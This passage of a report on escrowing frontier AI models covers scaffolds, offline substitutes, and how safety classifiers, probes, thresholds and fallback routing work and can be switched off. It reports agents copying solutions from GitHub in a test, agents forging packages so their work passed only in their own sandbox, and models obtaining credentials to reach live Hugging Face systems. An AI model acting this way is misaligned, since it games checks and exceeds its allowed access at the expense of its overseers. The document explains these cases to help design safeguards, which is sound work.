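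Fable 5's gap is about as large as the leaderboard's margin of error. The CORE-Bench rows also use different reasoning settings, with GPT-5.4's set higher in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. But reasoning settings could hardly explain why CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 read 56 per cent of its answers off images of charts in CORE-Agent, compared with 1 per cent in Codex CLI. It often did so after giving up on the paper's code, and this fallback worked only about half the time.

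*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, found no such gaps between the developers' scaffolds and METR's own general ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop for Opus 4.5 in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex beat a more elaborate METR scaffold for GPT-5 in 14.5 per cent. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. METR suggests that one reason is that people mostly use the commercial scaffolds interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

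Other controlled tests also found small differences. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 repaired tasks in three scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Scores of 96 or 97 per cent leave little room for a gap, but the results were similar on the 51 hardest tasks, where K3 solved 45, 41 and 45 in the three scaffolds, GLM-5.3 solved 43, 44 and 44, and Inkling solved 29, 21 and 32. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three established scaffolds with a minimal one, using four models on 58 chains of coding requests. None of the established scaffolds beat the minimal one with any model, and they did clearly worse in five of the twelve comparisons.

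The choice of scaffold changes small models' scores the most. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three small models in six scaffolds on 100 tasks, and the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 to 44 points. The simplest explanation is that weaker models need more help. In *FrogNano* (2026), switching to a scaffold with a few carefully chosen tools raised a four-billion-weight model's score from 8.3 to 37.2 per cent, while the much larger MiniMax-M2.5 scored 66.5 per cent with either scaffold.

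*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports an exception to this explanation. The study ran five models on general research tasks using three scaffolds. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models tested, had the widest gap between scaffolds, at 28 points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The scaffold that did worst with Opus also had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool, so the tools may explain part of the gap.

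The kind of work also matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how similarly two scaffolds rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.85 on an earlier version of CORE-Bench and 0.15 on a web-browsing test, though the second estimate is very uncertain. A beneficiary should be wary of assuming that a scaffold that works for coding will also work for browsing.

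### Writing a new scaffold or depositing the old one

A beneficiary could plausibly write its own scaffold. Mini-swe-agent, the minimal scaffold in several of these tests, began as a program of about 100 lines and gives the model only a command line. K3 and GLM-5.3 did about as well with it as with fuller scaffolds. Fan and colleagues found that models skilled with a command line could do without special file tools, often at much lower cost. Public scaffolds are also easy to download now and store with the deposit.

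However, developers train models around particular tools, so part of a model's capability depends on how well the scaffold suits it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Devstral-Small, which Mistral AI built with the company behind the OpenHands scaffold, solved 54 of the 100 tasks in OpenHands and 22 in mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower when moved to CORE-Agent. Models do not always do best in their developer's own scaffold, though, as the CORE-Bench results for Opus 4.6 showed.

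The first view holds up better for strong models that work through a command line, where switching to a sensible replacement scaffold lowered scores by zero to about ten points. The second is right about small models and about scaffolds that make a model work in an unfamiliar way. Since nobody can reliably tell in advance which case applies, a beneficiary that must replace the scaffold should try several on its own tasks before attributing poor results to the weights.

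The scaffold affects token use as well as accuracy. K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold that Dan and colleagues tested and 2.6 million in another, with almost the same score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, token use per solved task varied up to fortyfold between scaffolds, while success rates stayed within eight points. A beneficiary with eight chips could finish far fewer jobs each day with a scaffold that uses more tokens, although cached input would reduce the difference.

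Grade 2 requires the same behaviour from the same input. That input includes the system prompt and tool definitions, and the sampling and effort settings must also match. If the deposit contains all of these, the beneficiary can replay a saved conversation and check the model's next step without having the scaffold.

Grade 3 covers whole jobs, for which the original scaffold is worth having. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 per cent on CORE-Bench in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of that difference is chance, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A user whose daily task was among the 12 would still notice a change of scaffold. The source code takes up very little space, so the main obstacle to depositing it is secrecy. Claude Code, for example, is proprietary. A developer that refuses to deposit its scaffold should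 at least supply the prompts, the tool definitions and its scores on tasks the beneficiary can rerun.

### Services that nobody can freeze

The developer can put these parts of the system around the model into the deposit:

- the system prompts and the program that fills them in;
- the sampling and effort settings, with the order in which the engine applies them;
- the tool definitions and the code behind each tool;
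- the scaffold's source code, including its rules for trimming;
- the sandbox images, with every package already installed.

The last item has to include the packages because their sources disappear. Dan and colleagues had to patch two of the three scaffolds they used before they would install on some of the task images. One installer broke because its version of Linux was no longer supported and its package sources no longer worked.

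Live services are harder to preserve because they keep changing and often belong to somebody else. In Starace's tests, the search tool used the model provider's own search service where one existed, and a beneficiary cut off from the provider would lose that service along with the model. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the benchmark's developers dropped a task about downloading a YouTube video because the site's defences against bots kept changing. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists changed outside dependencies among the reasons why 28 of the 89 remaining tasks needed repairs.

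Internet access can account for a surprising amount of an agent's apparent skill. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The copying was cheating in a test, but programmers ordinarily reuse code they find online, and an agent without internet access can't do that.

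Each kind of service needs its own substitute:

| Live service | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Web search | A local index of chosen documents, with results in the layout that the model learned |
| Browser and websites | A browser image and saved copies of important sites |
| Software packages | A local mirror of the package libraries, with old versions kept |
| Email, calendars and other accounts | The beneficiary's own accounts, or a local server with the same interface |

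An interface specification makes these replacements possible. It should give the form of every request and reply, the length limits, the error messages and several real examples. An engineer can then write a small program that passes the model's search to a local index and returns the results in the original layout. The specification doesn't include the missing documents, so a ministry that needs foreign news or recent research has to obtain them separately.

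The developer can also record a service's responses and have the scaffold return them whenever the model makes the same request. This works well for testing one step at a time but poorly for a whole job, because the model may word a search slightly differently from the recorded run, leaving the scaffold with no matching response to return. A complete run against a local replacement tests the replacement as well as the model, so the beneficiary should compare its scores with the original service's only on tasks that need no outside information.

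Agents cut off from the internet may also forge software packages that they cannot download, as some of Dan and colleagues' agents did. The forged packages were not part of the submitted work, so the work passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed in a clean copy of it. A beneficiary that runs agents offline should check their work in a clean copy.

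## Safety classifiers, routers and fallback models

The deposit described so far contains one main model and its surrounding software, but a question to Claude Fable 5 could involve four models. A small detector monitors Fable 5's activations as it generates a response, and a separate classifier checks any exchange the detector flags. If the classifier blocks the exchange, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. The service may also use a fifth model, a draft model, for speed. A beneficiary who rebuilds only Fable 5 gets a service that answers some questions better than the original did, including questions that Anthropic had decided Fable 5 should not answer.

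### How the classifiers work

Anthropic described its basic method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers write a policy, called a constitution, that describes which content to allow and which to forbid. They use it to generate many artificial conversations and train classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request. Another scores the answer while the main model is still writing it, so the service can stop the answer partway. To change the policy, they edit the text and generate new examples.

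*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system increased computation by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic. Almost all real requests are harmless, so most of those refusals were probably mistakes. An organisation sending 10,000 requests a day would have seen about 38 refusals daily.

The 2026 system gives most of the work to a linear probe, a detector that reuses values the main model computes anyway. For each token, the probe takes the activations from every layer, multiplies each one by a number it learned in training, and adds them up:

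z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. Suppose there are three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8, and b is −1. The score is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, which corresponds to a 65 per cent probability of harm. A real probe reads far more activations. One for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion weights would need about eight billion.

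A single odd word can push the score up, so the system uses a running average. If one token scores 8 and the fifteen around it each score −4, the average is −3.25, and the service continues.

When the average passes a threshold, the service sends the exchange to a second-stage classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the question and the answer together, because the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked. The service then combines the two scores:

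z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the final score is −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the answer would go through.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal. The table compares the system with three earlier designs they built. The first row is their version of the 2025 system, and costs are relative to that row.

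| Design | Relative computing cost | Real requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038 |
| Very small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 |

If the system in the first row costs about as much as the original 2025 system, the newest design adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of serving the model. This estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models. The refusal rates also depend on tuning, since the rebuilt 2025 design refused about a fifth as many requests as the original.

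These classifiers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's covered much more, and Anthropic tuned them cautiously to release the model sooner. At launch they triggered in just under 5 per cent of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent, because a session can contain many requests, but Fable 5's users clearly triggered the safeguards far more often.

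### Where a blocked request goes

A router is the part of a service that selects which model answers a request. The router inside K3 is a different component, which picks experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives different rules for different ways of accessing the model.

| Where the request arrives | What happens when a classifier objects |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps | Opus 4.8 answers, and the app tells the user |
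| The interface for customers' programs | The service refuses and returns a reason, unless the customer has opted in to a fallback |
| Some other Anthropic interfaces | Opus 4.8 answers, and the customer cannot change this |

A ministry whose staff used the app therefore had a different service from a grid operator whose software used the programming interface. An agreement to reproduce Fable 5 "as deployed" would have to specify which one.

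The rule also defines the fallback as the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time. On a live service, the fallback improves whenever Anthropic releases a new Opus. A deposit has to specify a fixed version and include that model's own weights, tokenizer, template and kernels. Opus 4.8 also ran behind Anthropic's standard classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, so a complete copy would include those classifiers.

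A beneficiary with just enough chips for the main model would have no room for a second large one. It could instead refuse flagged requests, as the API does by default. This would save the most memory and still match a service that Anthropic offered.

Users can easily mistake rerouting for a fault in the model. After Fable 5 returned in July, many of them thought it had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that an outside tester took a day to establish that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Rerouting also hindered professional testers before the June withdrawal. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model, and that the fallback rate on one programming benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100 per cent, so a score on it would have measured Opus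 4.8.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

The same arrangement continues in Anthropic's current models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents them as one underlying model at one price. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 apply through one of two verification programmes, one for life sciences and the other for cybersecurity.

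An escrow agreement covering "the weights of Claude Fable 5.2" would therefore give the beneficiary Mythos 5.2's weights. To run Fable 5.2 as deployed, the beneficiary would also need the classifiers, the routing rules and a fallback model, which an agreement covering "Claude Fable 5.2 as deployed" would include.

An escrow agreement should list each safeguard and state whether it is on, because the name Mythos does not specify this. In June, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for its Mythos 5 partners. It also planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, released in September, describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as having more permissive safeguards and in another, on testing, as having none.

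Even with every classifier removed, the model would still refuse some requests because it was trained to. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. On the Claude app, safety instructions in the system prompt also improved its handling of harmful requests. A deposit with the right weights and system prompt would preserve both effects, although a beneficiary could rewrite the prompt in minutes and, with more work, retrain the weights.

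### Whether to deposit the safeguards

Safety classifiers add nothing to what a model can do, so a capability test can leave them out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this in July 2026, when they compared Kimi K3 with leading closed American models on hacking tasks. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals and measure maximum capability. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that, because the closed models' safeguards were disabled, the comparison does not reflect those models as customers ordinarily use them.

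The test would have been nearly useless with the classifiers on. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws that AISI and CAISI also used, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic reported hacking results only for Mythos 5, because Fable 5 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8.

A beneficiary can also miss a fault by comparing a rebuilt model that lacks safeguards with the published scores of one that has them. According to paddo, Anthropic's own table shows Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and a footnote attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, which triggered on tasks unrelated to hacking. Suppose a beneficiary rebuilt the model without classifiers and lost five points through a badly chosen number format. The rebuild's score would nearly match Fable 5.1's published score, so the rebuild would appear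 to have succeeded. The beneficiary should compare a rebuild without safeguards to Mythos 5.1's scores, and one with safeguards to Fable 5.1's.

Testing a model with its safeguards off also requires a securely isolated environment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had obtained credentials and reached Hugging Face's live systems while running with reduced safeguards in a test it thought was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly.

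All this supports leaving classifiers out of a capability test, but the deposit may still need them. The people who used Fable 5 had a service with classifiers, and a bare copy would give the beneficiary more than they had. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 reached 78 per cent of the available milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40, so a government that had relied on Fable 5 would nearly double its hacking capability on release. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups to build chemical or biological weapons, and a state usually has more resources than any group. The producer state would probably also be slower to consent to releasing a bare copy, since one reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards triggered the June directive.

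However, a beneficiary that holds all the files can switch the classifiers off. Only the contract or chip-signed proof that a classifier is running (see the section on certification) would prevent this. Depositing the classifiers therefore does little to restrain a determined government, but it does help one that wants to restrain its own staff, contractors and intruders. Such a government would also need to replace Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to catch misuse spread over many requests.

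A beneficiary could instead supply its own safeguards, because the developer's go out of date quickly. Fable 5's safeguards changed several times within three months. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the model at first gave degraded answers about building cutting-edge AI, and that Anthropic soon replaced this with the usual fallback. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) covered the new classifier in July, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that change in August.

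| Date in 2026 | Change to the safeguards |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with blocks on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities |
| By 11 June | Questions about building frontier AI go to Opus instead of receiving degraded answers |
| 1 July | New classifier for the technique in the Amazon report |
| By 7 August | About 85 per cent fewer biology blocks, with virology and toxicology still barred |
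| 1 September | Fable 5.1 allows all users to look for flaws in source code and has fewer mistaken blocks |

A copy frozen on 10 June would have kept blocking biology questions that Anthropic allowed by August. Some safeguards also protect the developer more than the public. A beneficiary in an emergency has little reason to run a classifier that stops users from copying Claude's abilities or building a rival model, though the developer might insist on it.

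The developer should deposit its classifiers as separate parts that the beneficiary can replace later. Without them, the beneficiary would have to build its own from nothing at release, which takes time and requires examples of dangerous requests in biology and chemistry, along with experts to judge them. The constitution shortens this work considerably because it can be used to generate new examples. The agreement can require particular safeguards at release and specify who may change them. It should also allow tests with all safeguards off.

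### When a detector no longer fits the model

The probe is the hardest of these parts to move because its weights fit the activations of one model. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Sonnet 4 for their experiments, but used Sonnet 4.5's activations for the system that guarded Sonnet 4.5. Probes that read every layer worked best in their tests, and even a small change in any layer affects the input to such a probe.

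A new number format or kernel slightly changes the activations throughout the model. Suppose the probe's scores on ordinary traffic follow a bell curve, and the developer has set the threshold so that 5.5 per cent of exchanges go to the second stage. If the new format raises every score by a fifth of a standard deviation, the share rises to 8.1 per cent, and the second stage needs about 50 per cent more compute. If it lowers every score by the same amount, the share falls to 3.6 per cent, and about a third of the exchanges that should go to the second stage no longer do. The main model's answers might be as good as before, so an ordinary benchmark would not reveal either problem.

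A change of format can also change the final decision. In the earlier example, the probe gave 2, the classifier −3 and the combination −0.25. If the format adds 0.5 to the probe's score, the combined score becomes 0.025, and with a threshold of zero the service now blocks a harmless answer. There seems to be no published measurement of how much a change of format moves a probe's scores, so the beneficiary would have to measure this itself.

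The serving engine also has to pass the activations to the probe. Public engines normally return only tokens, so a beneficiary who replaced the developer's engine might have to add this feature. The second-stage classifier is easier to move because it reads text. Changing the main model's format doesn't affect it directly, but its own format and tokenizer still have to be right.

If the probe's scores have all shifted by about the same amount, the engineer can repair it by changing only the constant b or the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds by running their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats, and choosing the value at which 0.1 per cent of them were refused. A beneficiary can do the same without any dangerous text.

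If the scores have changed unevenly, the engineer has to retrain the probe. Each training conversation has a single label, but harmful conversations usually open harmlessly, so if every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat harmless openings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the tokens by a softmax of the probe's scores, with a temperature of 1. A token that scores 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores −3, so the harmless opening hardly counts. Probes trained with neither this weighting nor averaged scores did worst in their tests. A beneficiary would need the training code as well as the examples to get a comparable probe.

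### The safeguard files to deposit

If the agreement includes safeguards, the deposit should hold:

- the weights of every classifier and probe, with their tokenizers and templates, and a note of which layers each probe reads;
- every threshold, the averaging rule and the numbers that combine the scores;
- the policy text, and the code that turns it into training examples;
- the test sets, with the scores that the live system gave them;
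- the routing rules for each way of reaching the service, including the messages that users see;
- the fallback model at a fixed version, with everything it needs in order to run;
- a dated log of changes to all of these.

A probe for a model the size of Gemma 3 27B has about 188,000 weights, which take up under 400 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The fallback model could take as much space as the main one.

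Much of the test set can consist of ordinary, harmless conversations. The developer can record the probe's score for each token, and the beneficiary can compare its own scores with those, much as it compares token numbers. The set should include near misses, such as a chemistry lesson or a question about securing a substation, because their scores lie closest to the threshold. Checking the refusal rate requires a larger set. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, 20,000 conversations would produce about 10 refusals, and chance could easily make that 7 or 13. With 200,000 conversations, the beneficiary would expect about 100 refusals, give or take 10.

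The beneficiary can use harmless conversations to check that its classifiers don't block ordinary users, but it needs a set of harmful exchanges to check that they still catch dangerous conversations. A developer may reasonably refuse to hand over this set with the rest, so the escrow agent could keep it in a separate sealed package and release it only to a small vetted team.

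## Writing the inventory of a complete deposit

A developer that lists a deposit's contents from memory will forget things the system needs, because its own servers supply many of them unnoticed. A library may load from another machine at start-up, or an old certificate may still let two programs connect. The manifest, the itemised list of everything in the deposit, should therefore start from a recording of the reference system as it runs.

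### Recording what the system touches

The developer sets up a copy of the reference system on machines with empty caches and runs tracing tools, which log every file a program opens, every library it loads and every network address it contacts. The caches have to be empty because the trace would miss the download of any file left over from an earlier run. For instance, vLLM's launch command for Kimi K3 gives only the model's name on Hugging Face, so a fresh machine would download the weights, along with Python code that one of the command's options allows the engine to run.

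A trace records only what happens during the run, so the test requests have to take every route through the service. They should include an image, a long document, a tool call and a question that a classifier blocks, or the fallback model may never load or appear in the log. A trace of the running service also misses the compilers, so the developer should trace a build from source too.

The tracing tools should record environment variables as well as files. These are named values that the operating system passes to a program. On AMD's chips, for example, vLLM's recipe for K3 uses one to choose between 16-bit and 8-bit activations in the expert layers.

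The developer then blocks one outside connection at a time and repeats the requests, because blocking them all at once would stop the system at the first failure and hide the others. The sample request in vLLM's recipe, which asks K3 to read a receipt from a picture on a cloud company's server, would fail immediately without a network. Other failures are easy to miss. If a service cannot reach a classifier on another machine, it may refuse every request, or it may let every request through, which looks like normal operation. The developer therefore has to compare the answers as well as read the error logs. One run with the clocks set several years ahead would also expose licence keys and certificates that expire.

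For each connection that proves necessary, the developer deposits a copy of whatever the connection reaches, supplies a local substitute, or records what the beneficiary will lose.

Passwords, access tokens and encryption keys need separate treatment. A key that opens the deposit's files has to reach the beneficiary outside the deposit, since nobody can use a key locked inside the archive it opens. A token for an outside service may stop working in a cutoff. Under Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template*, the depositor hands over the credentials for its cloud account and updates them after every change. That might work if a supplier goes bankrupt, but in a cutoff like that of June 2026, credentials for an American cloud account would probably be useless.

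The manifest lists everything that remains. Each entry should give an item's exact version, size, licence, dependencies and cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A version name alone may not identify one exact file. For example, vLLM's launch record for K3 identifies its software image by the label "kimi-k3", which the publisher could later attach to a different image.

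Dependencies matter because two correct files can be incompatible. SGLang's deployment guide specifies a separate image for K3 weights in NVFP4. A deposit that paired those weights with the ordinary image could pass every hash check and still not work. The parties sign the finished list, as the section on certification describes.

### An inventory for a 2.8-trillion-weight model

The table describes an imagined closed model of K3's size, with classifiers and a fallback model. The sizes of the main model's weights come from the earlier arithmetic, and the other sizes are rough estimates. Each item's grade is the lowest one that needs it. "Later" marks items the beneficiary doesn't need until it has to repair the system or move it to other chips.

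| Item | Form | Rough size | Grade | How its absence would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the live format | Tensor files | 1.6 TB | 1 | Nothing to load |
| Architecture code and settings | Source code, text | Under 10 MB | 1 | The engine refuses the weights, or the model writes nonsense |
| Tokenizer | Vocabulary, merge list, code | 10 MB | 1 | No usable input |
| Serving engine and kernels | Sealed software image | 20 GB | 1 | Nothing runs |
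| Operating system and drivers | Installers | 10 GB | 1 | Programs cannot find the chips |
| Firmware for chips and network cards | Vendors' packages | 5 GB | 1 | Chips or links fail to start, or run slowly |
| Decryption and licence keys | Small files, stored apart | Under 1 MB | 1 | The archive stays shut, or a program stops on its expiry date |
| Runbooks and manuals | Documents | 1 GB | 1 | Engineers lose days to known problems |
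| Chat template, parsers, grammars | Programs | Under 10 MB | 2 | Invented turns, lost tool calls |
| Launch options and environment variables | Text | Under 1 MB | 2 | Lower precision, shorter documents, slow answers |
| System prompts, tool definitions, sampling settings | Text | Under 10 MB | 2 | Changed manner, clumsy use of tools |
| Known-good sample outputs | Token numbers, scores, activations | 20 GB | 2 | Nobody can tell whether the rebuild is right |
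| Draft model | Weights and code | 10–100 GB | 3 | Normal answers at a fraction of the speed |
| Scaffold and sandboxes | Source code, images | 10 GB–1 TB | 3 | Long jobs fail or use more tokens |
| Search index, package mirror, other substitutes | Data and small servers | 1 TB or more | 3 | Searches and installations fail |
| Classifiers, probes, thresholds | Weights, code, text | 10–500 GB | 3 | Too many requests blocked, or none |
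| Fallback model with its own files | As for the main model | 1–2 TB | 3 | A refusal where users once got an answer |
| Full-precision master and conversion recipe | Tensor files, scripts, statistics | 5.6 TB | Later | A new number format costs quality |
| Engine and kernel source, build instructions | Source code, documents | 5 GB | Later | Faults stay unfixed and new chips unusable |
| Compilers and build tools | Installers | 10 GB | Later | The source will not build |

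Drivers have their own row because a software image still uses the host machine's operating-system kernel and drivers. According to vLLM's recipe, K3 fails at start-up on some machines with "unhandled system error" because the host's kernel or network driver lacks a newer method of sharing memory with the chips. One setting makes the software use the older method. An engineer with the recipe can fix this in minutes, but an engineer with only the error message could spend a day on it.

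The sample outputs take up space because the most useful ones are values recorded inside the model. A model with K3's dimensions passes 7,168 numbers from layer to layer for each token. At 16 bits each, a record from all 93 layers takes 7,168 × 93 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes per token. The scores for all 163,840 vocabulary entries add 0.3 megabytes, so ten thousand tokens need about 17 gigabytes. An engineer can use these records to find the first layer where a rebuilt model goes wrong, which isn't possible with finished answers alone.

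### Training data, training code and optimiser state

Depositors usually leave out whatever they used only to make the model, such as the optimiser state, the running averages that the training software keeps for every weight. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two per weight, so at 32 bits each the state for a model of this size takes up 22.4 terabytes, three times as much as the master and the live copy together. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme that grades how completely developers publish their models, requires the final optimiser state where there is one. A beneficiary would want it only to resume the original training run where it stopped, since smaller amounts of further training normally start with a fresh state.

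Training data raises copyright and privacy problems, and a ministry that only wants to run the model doesn't need it. A beneficiary might still ask for it to search for planted examples that could trigger hidden behaviour, or to train a successor if it expects a cutoff to last years. Training a successor would also take far more chips than running the model.

Fine-tuning code is more useful, because a beneficiary may need to correct the model's behaviour or retrain a probe. Sorting files by whether they belong to "training" is also risky. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights with three pieces of training infrastructure. One of them, FlashKDA, is the kernel vLLM uses to process K3's prompts. Excluding software labelled as training infrastructure would have removed part of the serving engine, whereas a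 trace of the files the engine loads would have included FlashKDA.

### What existing lists leave out

The software industry already keeps inventories of this kind, called bills of materials. Two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have additions for AI. The Model Openness Framework and the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI list what a developer must publish to call a model open. Commercial escrow agents have their own lists. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?*, a vendor's sales page, claims that a complete deposit covers four layers: models, deployment settings, prompts with agent definitions, and workflows.

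| Item | SPDX 3.0 AI fields | CycloneDX | Openness Framework | Open Source AI Definition | Codekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Not named | Optional | Recommended | Required | Not named |
| Chat template | Not named | Optional | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Drivers and firmware | Not named | Optional | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| System prompts | Not named | Name reserved, no fields | Not named | Not named | Included |
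| Sample outputs | Not named | Not named | Optional | Not named | Not named |

The gaps in SPDX were partly deliberate. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the working group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36, few of them compulsory, because it put wide adoption ahead of completeness. The result suits regulators and lawyers better than engineers. The fields in ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* cover energy use, limitations and training, and many are free text. The download location is compulsory, but a beneficiary may be unable to reach that address in a cutoff. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile concern only licences.

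Other parts of SPDX fit escrow better. According to SPDX, its build profile records the settings and environment variables used to compile a program. In January 2026, SPDX released a draft of version 3.1 for testing, which adds hardware, services and operations (SPDX 2026). According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet 2026), the draft covers links between software and firmware and has a place for export-control classifications. The parties would need these classifications before releasing a deposit across a border.

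CycloneDX is more specific about models. Its *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* has named properties for the number of attention heads, the activation function and the quantization format, but none for the tokenizer's pre-splitting rule, the base of the position encoding or the number of experts per token. Users have to invent names for these settings, whose values can be wrong without causing an error. Some names in the taxonomy's examples also differ from its definitions, which could break an automatic check. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), which made CycloneDX a formal standard, includes hardware and services, so the format can cover the rest of the machine. CycloneDX also defines an "operations" inventory of what is actually running, which comes closest to a traced manifest. A depositor could reasonably use this format and add the missing properties.

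The openness lists serve a different purpose from an escrow inventory. The Model Openness Framework requires its inventory file to leave out any component without an open licence, which would be harmful in escrow because the list would omit proprietary drivers. The file also has no field for hashes.

Codekeeper claims to update deposits every day. That helps with prompts, which change often, but a new prompt stored beside an old classifier could form a combination that the developer never ran, so each update should be a complete, dated set. Iron Mountain's older offer for ordinary software is closer to what a model needs for its underlying software and hardware. *Escrow verification services*, the company's page, calls source code alone insufficient and promises an inventory of compilers, libraries, operating systems and hardware.

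### Source code or a sealed image

A developer can deposit its serving software as source code, as a sealed image of the compiled program, or both. The image is quicker to use and contains the exact kernels that produced the sample outputs. It also hides most of the developer's methods, though a skilled team could recover some by decompiling it.

Developers have a real reason to hold back the source code. Weights lose value as better models appear, but a rival could build a clever kernel or scheduling method into its next product. But the beneficiary is already getting the weights, which cost far more to produce. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the developer's lead comes from its serving software, which outsiders cannot easily judge.

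The beneficiary needs source code most when something changes, such as the hardware. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), coding agents that could read published kernels wrote a version of K3's prompt-processing kernel for AMD's MI350X that ran 7.3 times as fast as a public general-purpose one. The researchers also recompiled one of the agents' kernels for NVIDIA's B300 without changing a line. It ran 3.54 times as fast as FlashKDA, compared with 3.02 times for the best of three kernels from another group. Each result comes from a single run. With only a sealed image, there would have been no source to read or recompile. A beneficiary without source would have to do something like the work that Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now* describes for adding a new model to an engine, which covers model code, fast kernels, and everything from tokenization to tool calling.

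A state also has a security reason to ask for the source code. It wants the deposit because it fears a cutoff, and it cannot easily check a sealed image for code that contacts the developer or disables the software on a set date. Reading the source can rule out such code only if the state can compile that source into the program it runs, which requires the compilers and build instructions. Escrow agents often find the instructions missing, as the section on testing shows.

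Depositing both the image and the source, with different release terms, addresses most of these concerns. The beneficiary would get the image at any release. The source would stay sealed until the image had a fault that nobody could work around, the beneficiary had to change chips, or the developer closed down. The image would be enough for a ban of a few weeks, but over several years the chips would wear out and the beneficiary would need the source.

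### Software the developer does not own

A developer cannot promise to deposit what belongs to someone else. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow* gives the example of a word processor that includes another company's spell checker. The word processor's supplier may not have the spell checker's source code, or may have no right to deposit it.

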